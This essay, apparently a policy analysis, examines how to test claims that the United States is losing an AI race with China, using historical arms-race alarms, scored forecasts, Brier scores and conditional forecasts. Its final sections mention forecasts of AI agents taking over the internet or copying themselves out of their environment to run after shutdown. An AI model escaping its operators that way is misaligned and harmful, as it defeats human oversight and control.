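| Case | Claim | Who gained | Evidence at the time | What was true | Response | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval scare, 1909 | Germany might have 17 or more dreadnoughts by spring 1912 | Arms makers, the opposition | Krupp's expansion, early contracts | Germany had 9 | Britain ordered eight ships instead of four | About £8 million |
| German bomb, 1939–45 | Germany might get the bomb first | No obvious seller | German physics, Czech uranium | Germany decided against a rush in June 1942 | Manhattan Project | About $2 billion |
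| Soviet bomb, 1946–49 | Mid-1953 was the most probable date | No obvious seller | Ore surveys, against reports of calcium | The Soviets tested one in August 1949 | Detection flights, then a military build-up | Surprise, then part of a large rise in spending |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Japan would overtake American computing | Researchers, computer companies | Japan's plan and its success in other industries | Japan missed many goals | MCC, Strategic Computing, looser antitrust law | About $1 billion for Strategic Computing |
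| 5G, 2018 | America would lose unless local rules changed | Phone companies | An industry ranking, slow permits | China led in users, but industry gained little by 2023 | Limits on local fees and reviews | Staff time and lost fees |

People with something to gain exaggerated the threat or the prize in all three cases where they played a large part. In the other two cases, the people making the estimates had nothing to gain. Scientists overestimated the threat of a German bomb, and CIA analysts underestimated the Soviets. These five cases are only weak evidence that having something to gain predicts error. If it made no difference, the one underestimate would still have had a 40% chance of being in one of the two cases where the estimators had nothing to gain. Adding the missile gap, from which Convair gained, lowers that chance only to 33%.

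People with a stake in the outcome can also know things that others don't. Mulliner knew that Krupp was expanding, and Gillen was right that permits took too long, as even Rosenworcel agreed. Their stake mattered more when nobody else checked their figures. CTIA commissioned the ranking of countries and gave the FCC forecasts of jobs and investment. The ranking also took account of each country's infrastructure policies, so America could move up partly by doing what CTIA wanted.

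### Choosing the cases

Belfield and Ruhl use the missile gap and the German bomb to argue that officials should examine claims of a race calmly and gather better intelligence before acting on them. They don't think every such claim is false, but they worry that AI may be especially prone to false alarms, because software is harder to inspect than missiles and a country can easily fake progress. Their advice is good, but both of their main examples are false alarms, and someone who wanted the opposite conclusion could choose the Soviet bomb and Sputnik.

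A list of false alarms is no evidence of how common they are, because a critic could find five whether 20% or 80% of all alarms were false. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter was more systematic in the 1970s, in work that Trachtenberg (2020) praises in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*. Wohlstetter compared 51 forecasts of Soviet strategic forces from the 1960s and early 1970s with what the Soviets later deployed. In 42 of them, even the high end of the forecast range was too low. But many of the forecasts were about the same few weapons programmes, so they should count as far fewer than 51 separate cases.

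An alarm can also prevent what it predicted, and then look false even though it was right. This probably didn't happen in 1909. Large warships took two to three years to build, so Britain's decision came too late to much affect how many Germany had by March 1912. Hitler turned down a crash programme before the start in earnest of the Manhattan Project, which he didn't know about. American spending can't explain why Japanese researchers missed their goals either. The 5G alarm is more likely to have changed the result, because its supporters could say that America caught up with China thanks to the FCC.

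### How far five cases can shift a probability

Suppose someone has no idea what share of alarms are right and considers every share equally likely. If *r* alarms out of *n* turn out to be right, their best estimate of the share is

(*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

An alarm could count as right if the rival was at least as close as it implied. Strauss's warning about the Soviet bomb and CTIA's 5G warning about China would then both count, giving an estimate that 3/7, or 43%, of such alarms are right, with a 90% chance that the true share is between 15% and 73%. If the 5G alarm counts as false because CTIA exaggerated the stakes, the estimate falls to 29% and the range becomes 6% to 58%. Even if the five cases were a random sample, which they aren't, they would barely narrow down the true share.

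People who already have other evidence should change their minds less. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that China is close enough to win, based on evidence worth as much as 20 past cases. Five more cases, with the alarm right in only one, would lower the estimate from 10 in 20 to 11 in 25, or 44%. In the earlier example of a testing rule, *q* would fall from 0.015 to about 0.013, and the risk of harm needed to justify the rule would fall from about 2.4% to 2.3%. Past races therefore shouldn't change anyone's view of a safety measure by much.

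### A fair reference class

A *reference class* is the set of similar past cases from which people calculate how often something happens. Researchers would have to decide which cases belong in it before looking at how each turned out. That isn't easy, since even "arms race" is difficult to define, as an article in War on the Rocks acknowledges. One workable rule would be to include every official American forecast since 1945 of when a named rival would match or overtake the United States in a particular technology.

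The class must include reassuring forecasts as well as alarming ones, or it will leave out mistakes like the one about the Soviet bomb. It should count repeated forecasts about one programme as a single case. The people who judge whether each forecast was right should not know which side the results would help, and they should also record what governments did in response.

To test the race argument against safety measures, researchers would need to look only at past claims that a particular rule would make a country fall behind. Of the five cases, only 5G clearly involves such a claim. The local rules were mostly about fees, appearance and street works, so relaxing them risked much less than dropping tests for dangerous AI would. At least 28 states passed their own laws on small cells, and many of these laws restricted local governments more than the FCC did. Comparing how quickly small cells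 spread in those states and in the others would still help to show how much difference the local rules made.

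## Testing race claims with forecasts

Earlier arms races should shift an estimate of China's chances by only a few percentage points. People have been predicting the result of the AI race itself since 2017, and some of the dates they gave have passed. Those who said China would take the lead have mostly been wrong so far, while those who expected it to stay far behind have often underestimated it. Few people on either side gave a probability, so nobody can score most of their predictions exactly.

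### Predictions since 2017

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, treated the timetable in China's new AI plan as a forecast. He said China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and "dominate the industries" by 2030, according to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017).

His forecast for 2020 was wrong. In January 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, concluded that the United States still had a substantial lead, though China was closing the gap quickly. Tech Wire Asia's *China is way ahead in the AI game, leaving the US behind* (2021) reports this conclusion, although its title states the opposite. Whether he was right about 2025 depends on the measure. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, but China was ahead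 in scientific publications and robots.

At the same event, Schmidt said he assumed the American lead would last another five years, after which China would "catch up extremely quickly". This contradicts his date of 2020, and someone who makes two incompatible predictions can later quote whichever came true. The five-year forecast turned out to be the better one.

Military.com's *Google Exec* (2017) reported the forecast as a warning of what would happen if America didn't change its mindset. Schmidt could therefore say that China fell short because America heeded the warning. That may partly explain the shortfall in 2025, but it doesn't explain the one in 2020, because the final report of his national security commission and the broad controls on chip exports both came later.

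Nicolas Chaillan, the Pentagon's first chief software officer, resigned in 2021 over the slow pace of change in the armed forces. That October he said the race was "already over" and that America had no fighting chance against China "in 15 to 20 years", according to DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021). American companies went on to build all the leading models of the next few years, so the race was not over. His longer forecast ends between 2036 and 2041. Insurance Journal (2021) mentions Western intelligence assessments that China was likely to dominate AI sooner, within about a decade.

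The Next Web's *Sorry former Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning* (2021) appeared as a reply four days after the DW article. It was right that America hadn't lost, but "nowhere near" could mean almost any distance. A little over three years later, a Chinese model ranked third in the world on a well-known leaderboard.

In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly claimed that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project." Because the claim described something already under way, the fair test is whether evidence of the project has turned up. Transformer found no sign of a concerted state effort even years later, which counts against the claim.

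### After DeepSeek R1

David Sacks said in January 2025 that R1 showed the race to be "very competitive", which described the present and made no prediction. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) did make one that July, writing that the gap "should widen" if technical trends held and export controls increasingly hampered China. It didn't say when or by how much. The gap seems to have narrowed in early 2026, but CNAS could say that its condition wasn't met, because the Trump administration had let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China.

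The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of AI development. In the scenario behind its *Why America Wins*, China trails the United States by three to six months through 2028 and never quite catches up, mainly because it lacks computing power. Recorded Future (2025), a security intelligence company, had estimated the same gap in May 2025. Most recent estimates put the gap at four to nine months, so the scenario is roughly right so far, or slightly understates the gap. A Chinese lead before 2029 would refute it, as would a gap that settled at a year.

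In November 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". He blamed Chinese energy subsidies and proposals by American states that he said could produce "50 new regulations". Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) quotes a statement from later the same day in which he put China "nanoseconds behind". A week earlier he had called America "well ahead", and in April he had described the competition as a "long-term, infinite race". His prediction is too vague to score because he gave no date and an infinite race has no winner.

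*AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the annual State of AI Report, is unusual because its writers grade their own forecasts. In 2025 they predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard within a year. They graded this a hit because Kimi K3 came first on a web development leaderboard in July 2026. But before grading it, they had written in *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar", and by that standard the forecast missed.

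Forecasters who doubted China have made clearer mistakes. In October 2024, RAND began asking volunteers whether a Chinese language model would rank in the top three on Chatbot Arena within a year. The 88 participants' final collective forecast was a 30% chance, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model* (2024). DeepSeek R1 ranked third on 23 January 2025, less than four months after RAND first asked.

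Eight people on the forecasting website Metaculus estimated how many significant AI systems America would produce for every Chinese one in 2024. Metaculus' *What will be the US : China ratio* records a median of 4.73, with the middle half of the forecast running from 3.75 to 5.82. Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* reports that Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones that year, a ratio of 2.7. Metaculus has yet to settle the question and may count differently, but the forecasters seem to have underestimated China.

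| Made | Prediction | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Altman: China has an AGI Manhattan Project | – | No public evidence |
| Nov 2017 | Schmidt: China catches up | 2020 | Wrong |
| Nov 2017 | Schmidt: China is better | 2025 | Wrong for models, right for publications and robots |
| Nov 2017 | Schmidt: China dominates AI industries | 2030 | Open |
| Oct 2021 | Chaillan: the race is over | 2021 | Wrong |
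| Oct 2021 | Chaillan: America has no chance | 2036–2041 | Open |
| Oct 2021 | The Next Web: China is nowhere near winning | – | Too vague |
| Oct 2024 to Jan 2025 | RAND's volunteers: 70% chance that no Chinese model reaches the top three | Oct 2025 | One did |
| 2025 | AI Futures Project: China is 3–6 months behind | Through 2028 | Roughly right so far |
| July 2025 | CNAS: the gap should widen | – | Too vague |
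| Oct 2025 | State of AI Report: a Chinese laboratory tops a major leaderboard | Oct 2026 | Right only for a specialised one |
| Nov 2025 | Huang: China will win | – | Too vague |

Journalists are more likely to report a startling forecast than a dull one, so these predictions are not a random sample. But they give some reason to distrust both those who say China is about to take over and those who say it can't keep up.

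### How to make a prediction that someone can score

Huang's remark could become a proper forecast in six steps:

1. Name the finish line. For example, China wins if one of its companies has the most capable public AI model in the world.
2. Choose a measure, such as the highest score on Epoch AI's index.
3. Set a date, such as 31 December 2027.
4. Name a judge, and a substitute in case the judge stops publishing results.
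5. Ask for a probability.
6. Score it when the date arrives.

The choice of measure can decide the result. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the AI Index, wrote that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", while Epoch AI's average gap was seven months. Stanford was looking at users' votes on Chatbot Arena, where Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and Alibaba's had 1,449. A 54-point difference means that users would prefer the American model about 58% of the time. The American advantage is therefore small in ordinary conversation, but it may be large in hacking or research, which matter more to most versions of the race argument.

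Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) is a good example of how to word a forecast question so that even a close result can be settled. It specified the leaderboard, the column to read and the time of day on 13 November 2026 when someone would read it. If two companies tied, the one with the higher score would win, and if their scores were also equal, the one with more votes would win.

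### Scoring a probability

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives China a 90% chance of having the best model on the chosen date, another gives it 30%, and an American model is best. Their scores are

0.9² = 0.81 and 0.3² = 0.09.

If the Chinese model had been best, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.49. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

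Under this rule exaggeration doesn't pay. A forecaster who believes that the chance is 30%, and says so, can expect a score of

0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

If the same forecaster says 90% to alarm Congress, the expected score is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57. Understating the chance also worsens the expected score.

RAND's volunteers scored 0.49 (lower is better) with their final forecast of 30%, which was worse than if they had said 50%. Their forecast of 24% in late November 2024 would have scored 0.58. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024), one volunteer had put the chance at 4% in October, which would have scored 0.92. These scores don't prove that the volunteers were bad forecasters, because events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

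Only forecasts made at about the same time are worth comparing. Struct, a website that tracks prediction markets, lists trades on whether a Chinese model would have the top score on Chatbot Arena by the end of 2025. The most recent buyers paid 0.1 cents for a share that would pay a dollar if that happened, which implies a chance of about 0.1%. That forecast would score almost perfectly, since no Chinese model had taken and held first place, but predicting this in the last days of the year takes little foresight.

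### Questions for each premise

The race argument has six premises, so testing it requires at least six forecasting questions. Georgetown University's CSET used a similar method to study scenarios for American and Chinese technology policy. It broke each scenario into measurable quantities, asked a crowd to forecast them, and compared the forecasts with projections of past trends. The questions below apply this method to the race argument.

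| Premise | Sample question | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| The rival seeks the same prize | By the end of 2028, will China's government announce a national project that pools computing power to build AGI? | Three China scholars, named in advance |
| The rival is close enough | How many months will the best public Chinese model trail the best American one on 31 December 2028? | Epoch AI's index |
| The measure costs enough time | Will New York's RAISE Act delay the release of any frontier model by more than 14 days in 2027? | Auditors who can see the developers' records |
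| Leading brings a lasting advantage | If either country is at least nine months ahead at the end of 2027, will it still be at the end of 2029? | Epoch AI's index |
| The rival's lead would be worse than haste | By the end of 2028, will most of China's leading developers have published tests of whether their models help with biological weapons? | A research group, using a list of developers fixed in advance |
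| No agreement is available | By the end of 2028, will the United States and China agree to inspections of each other's data centres? | The published text of the agreement |

Some of these questions fit their premises better than others. A secret project wouldn't count as an announcement, and a nine-month lead in models is not military dominance. The fifth question covers only how careful Chinese companies are, not how bad it would be to live under Chinese dominance. That is mostly a question of values, so two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about the policy.

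Huang, Trump or Speaker Johnson could answer all six in a few minutes. Their answers would show roughly how likely they think a given safety measure is to change who leads the race, and whether they really believe this is close to certain.

### One forecast if the law passes, another if it doesn't

A *conditional forecast* assumes that some other event happens. Since the race argument is about what a safety measure would do, the most useful forecasts come in pairs. For Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before release, the pair could be:

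- If Congress passes the act by the end of 2027, how many months will the best public Chinese model trail the best American one on 31 December 2028?
- If Congress doesn't pass it by then, how many months will the gap be?

OpenAI warned in 2025 that the race would be "effectively over" if only Chinese developers could train freely on copyrighted material. It gave no date or way to measure the outcome, and it didn't give a matching estimate of China's chances if American developers got the access they wanted.

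The difference between the two answers may not equal the law's effect, because whatever leads Congress to pass the law may also affect the gap. This is called *confounding*.

Suppose the act would have no effect at all. America's lead is equally likely to be nine months or three, and Congress is more willing to regulate when the lead is long. It passes the act 60% of the time if the lead is nine months and 20% of the time if it is three. If the act passes, there is then a 75% chance that the lead is the long one, so good forecasters expect a gap of

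0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 3 = 7.5 months.

If the act doesn't pass, the chance of the long lead is only a third, and forecasters expect a lead of 5 months. The act has no effect on America's lead, but a careless reader would conclude that it adds two and a half months.

Confounding can also make a law look harmful. If an accident stops work at several American laboratories and frightens Congress into passing the act, the lead will shrink after the act passes, but the accident will be the cause.

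Forecasters can reduce the problem by adding conditions, though this only deals with causes someone has thought of. For example, they could estimate the gap twice, once assuming the act passes and once assuming it fails. Both estimates would also assume that America is six months ahead on the day of the vote and that no major accident has happened.

### Staggered laws and coin tosses

States often adopt similar laws at different times, which makes their effects easier to separate. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and the RAISE Act will follow in January 2027, so researchers can check whether release delays increase sharply after each date. If delays increase sharply both times but not in between, the laws are probably responsible.

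Comparing states whose laws take effect at different times works less well for AI than for most products. A developer that sells a model across the country has to follow California's law wherever its offices are, so there is no group of unregulated American frontier developers to compare it with. The gap with China is also national, so it can't be compared between states. Staggered state laws are therefore better evidence about delays, or about how readily hospitals and small firms use AI, than about the US lead over China.

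A lottery would give clearer answers. Suppose an agency is considering 20 testing rules and asks for a pair of forecasts about each. It announces that it will pick two rules at random and toss a coin to decide whether to adopt them, while deciding the other 18 in the usual way. It scores forecasters only on those two rules, and they don't know in advance which two it will pick. Because the adoption of those two depends only on the coin, forecasters do best by estimating what each rule would do. The agency can then use their estimates for all 20.

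The drawback is that the agency has to follow the coin toss even when it dislikes the result, so it should randomize only rules it is undecided about. Congress would never decide the MONITOR Act by lottery, but the government's testing centre could randomly assign new models to a two-week or four-week test and measure how much the extra two weeks delayed the developers' next models. With only about five frontier laboratories, collecting enough cases would take years.

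Even a perfect experiment might not detect the effect of a light rule. The tests and paperwork in SB 53 probably shorten America's lead by less than a week, and estimates of the lead differ by months. If forecasters expected almost the same lead with the law as without it, that would be strong evidence against the claim that the law would make America lose the race, though they couldn't say whether it shortens the lead by two days or ten.

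### Current forecasts of the gap

Sentinel, a team of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, has made two forecasts that are relevant to when China will match American models from the first half of 2026. In April, its average forecast for the arrival of an open-source model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. Later in the year, Sentinel gave a 73% chance that by March 2027 a Chinese model would reach the level of Anthropic's Fable, defined as a score of at least 160 on Epoch AI's index.

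A reader asked whether the forecasters had moved their estimate back by three months. They may not have, because someone who gives a 50% chance by December could well give 73% by March. One forecaster added that a chip shortage might stop China from continuing its past trend.

The earlier of the two forecasts will soon reach its deadline, and whether it counts as correct depends on who judges it. One Zhipu model reportedly matches Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks, but no Chinese model is close to the best American models on broad indexes.

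In Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023), 14 people forecast how many months would pass between a Western developer training a model with 10²⁶ computing operations and a Chinese developer doing the same. That is about five times as many operations as GPT-4 needed. When forecasting closed in January 2025, the median was 11.6 months, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 6.6 to 16.1 months. The median is longer than most estimates of the gap in ability. The forecast and those estimates could both be right, because a Chinese company with better methods, or access to an American model's answers, may need less computing power to reach the same level.

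A survey of 350 foreign policy experts is harder to interpret because it counts opinions. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 46% expected only a few actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to have that ability. The 54% is the share of experts who held this view, not the probability that AI will spread. The experts also thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules, but Brandt and Segal call it "a dim prospect" and give no probability.

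### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

A delay of a few weeks in 2027 is unlikely to decide who builds AGI first if AGI is decades away, but it matters more if AGI is two years away.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AI that could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and a median superforecaster forecast of 2047. Letting the panel decide is a useful way to settle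 whether a system counts as AGI, although the panel may change its standards before then.

The same panel has underestimated AI in the short run. The experts' median forecast for the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, measured by the time a human expert would need. Before the survey closed, METR found that Mythos Preview could already manage 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is a reason to treat the 2050 date with some caution, though progress on software tasks may be weak evidence about the hardest occupations.

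A forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't cover which country will build it, how long that country's lead will last, or whether a testing rule would change either.

### Few trials and rare disasters

It takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. Suppose that independent events each have a 30% chance of happening, and one forecaster correctly says 30% every time while another says 50%. After ten events, the better forecaster has the better total score only about 65% of the time. After 50 events, this rises to about 92%. There have been perhaps a dozen checkable predictions about the AI race so far, and many of them are not independent. DeepSeek R1, for example, proved a whole group of forecasters wrong at once.

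Scores are nearly useless for disasters that happen once or never. If one person gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance, another gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen, they score 0.000001 and 0.01. Both scores look excellent, but the second person thought the risk was a hundred times as high, which is easily enough to change whether a safety measure is worth adopting. Forecasts of a permanent Chinese lead have the same problem. People can score forecasts of smaller events that should come first, such as the theft of a model or a growing gap in hacking ability, but they would still have to argue for the link between those events and the disaster.

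### Secrecy and refusals to bet

According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks*, neither government has much reason to disclose its progress or its problems, so outsiders often learn how the two countries compare only when something surprises them. The report's example is R1, which showed that the gap was much narrower than people had assumed.

Companies are sometimes more candid about how far behind they are. At a conference at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that speakers there doubted that China would catch up soon. Such remarks are useful evidence, although a company that wants more chips or state support has a reason to stress its shortages.

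A forecast can also affect whether it comes true, by provoking the rival or by prompting a response that proves it false. Conditional forecasts help with this. For example, Schmidt could have given one date that assumed America would cut its research budget, as Trump had proposed in 2017, and another that assumed it wouldn't.

The simplest obstacle is that many advocates won't give a probability. A politician who said "12%" in a speech would sound weak, and a refusal doesn't make the claim false. Bets would do little to discipline companies either. Huang has called China a $50 billion opportunity for Nvidia, which is far more than he might lose on a forecasting website. Senators could do more by putting the questions to witnesses in writing, as they already do after hearings, and reading out the answers when the witnesses next testify.

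### The same test for warnings about AI

People who warn about AI should have to meet the same standard. Dario Amodei has estimated a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, without saying by when. In September 2026 he warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, but he gave no probability, so the warning would not be wrong even if nothing happened.

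In May and June 2026, the median expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the general public 35%. If such an event happened, the experts thought there was a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two expert medians gives a chance of roughly 16% by 2031, a date soon enough to check the forecast.

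The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if AI progress was slow until 2030 and 5% if it was rapid. Supporters of a slower pace can't infer from this that slowing down would cut the risk by four percentage points, because these conditional forecasts have the same weakness as the pair about the MONITOR Act. A world where AI turns out to be hard to improve differs from ours in more than speed, and a limit on American companies alone might not slow the world's progress. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of this type with eight experts and ten superforecasters, who predicted the effects of AI that speeds up its own development.

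It is also hard to judge whether warnings about AI have come true. The institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the American government, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Just after the survey closed, the White House imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count this because Anthropic had already released them. Two weeks later, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. It did so before the broad launch, but this was, at least officially, only a request.

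The State of AI Report predicts that by the autumn of 2027 an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model. It also predicts that an AI agent will copy itself out of its environment and keep running after its operators shut down the original. These predictions are specific enough to check, but they come without probabilities. Of the report's 69 graded forecasts since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. That record is useful, but nobody can tell whether the forecasters were overconfident without knowing how sure they were of each forecast.

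Amodei's warning about the internet could be tested fairly if he and Trump, who has said that the critics' fears "won't happen", each gave a probability that unauthorised AI agents would control at least a million computers by 12 September 2027. Suppose Amodei said 20% and Trump said 0%. If it didn't happen by that date, Amodei would score 0.04 and Trump would score 0, the best possible. If it did, Amodei would score 0.64 and Trump would score 1, the worst possible.
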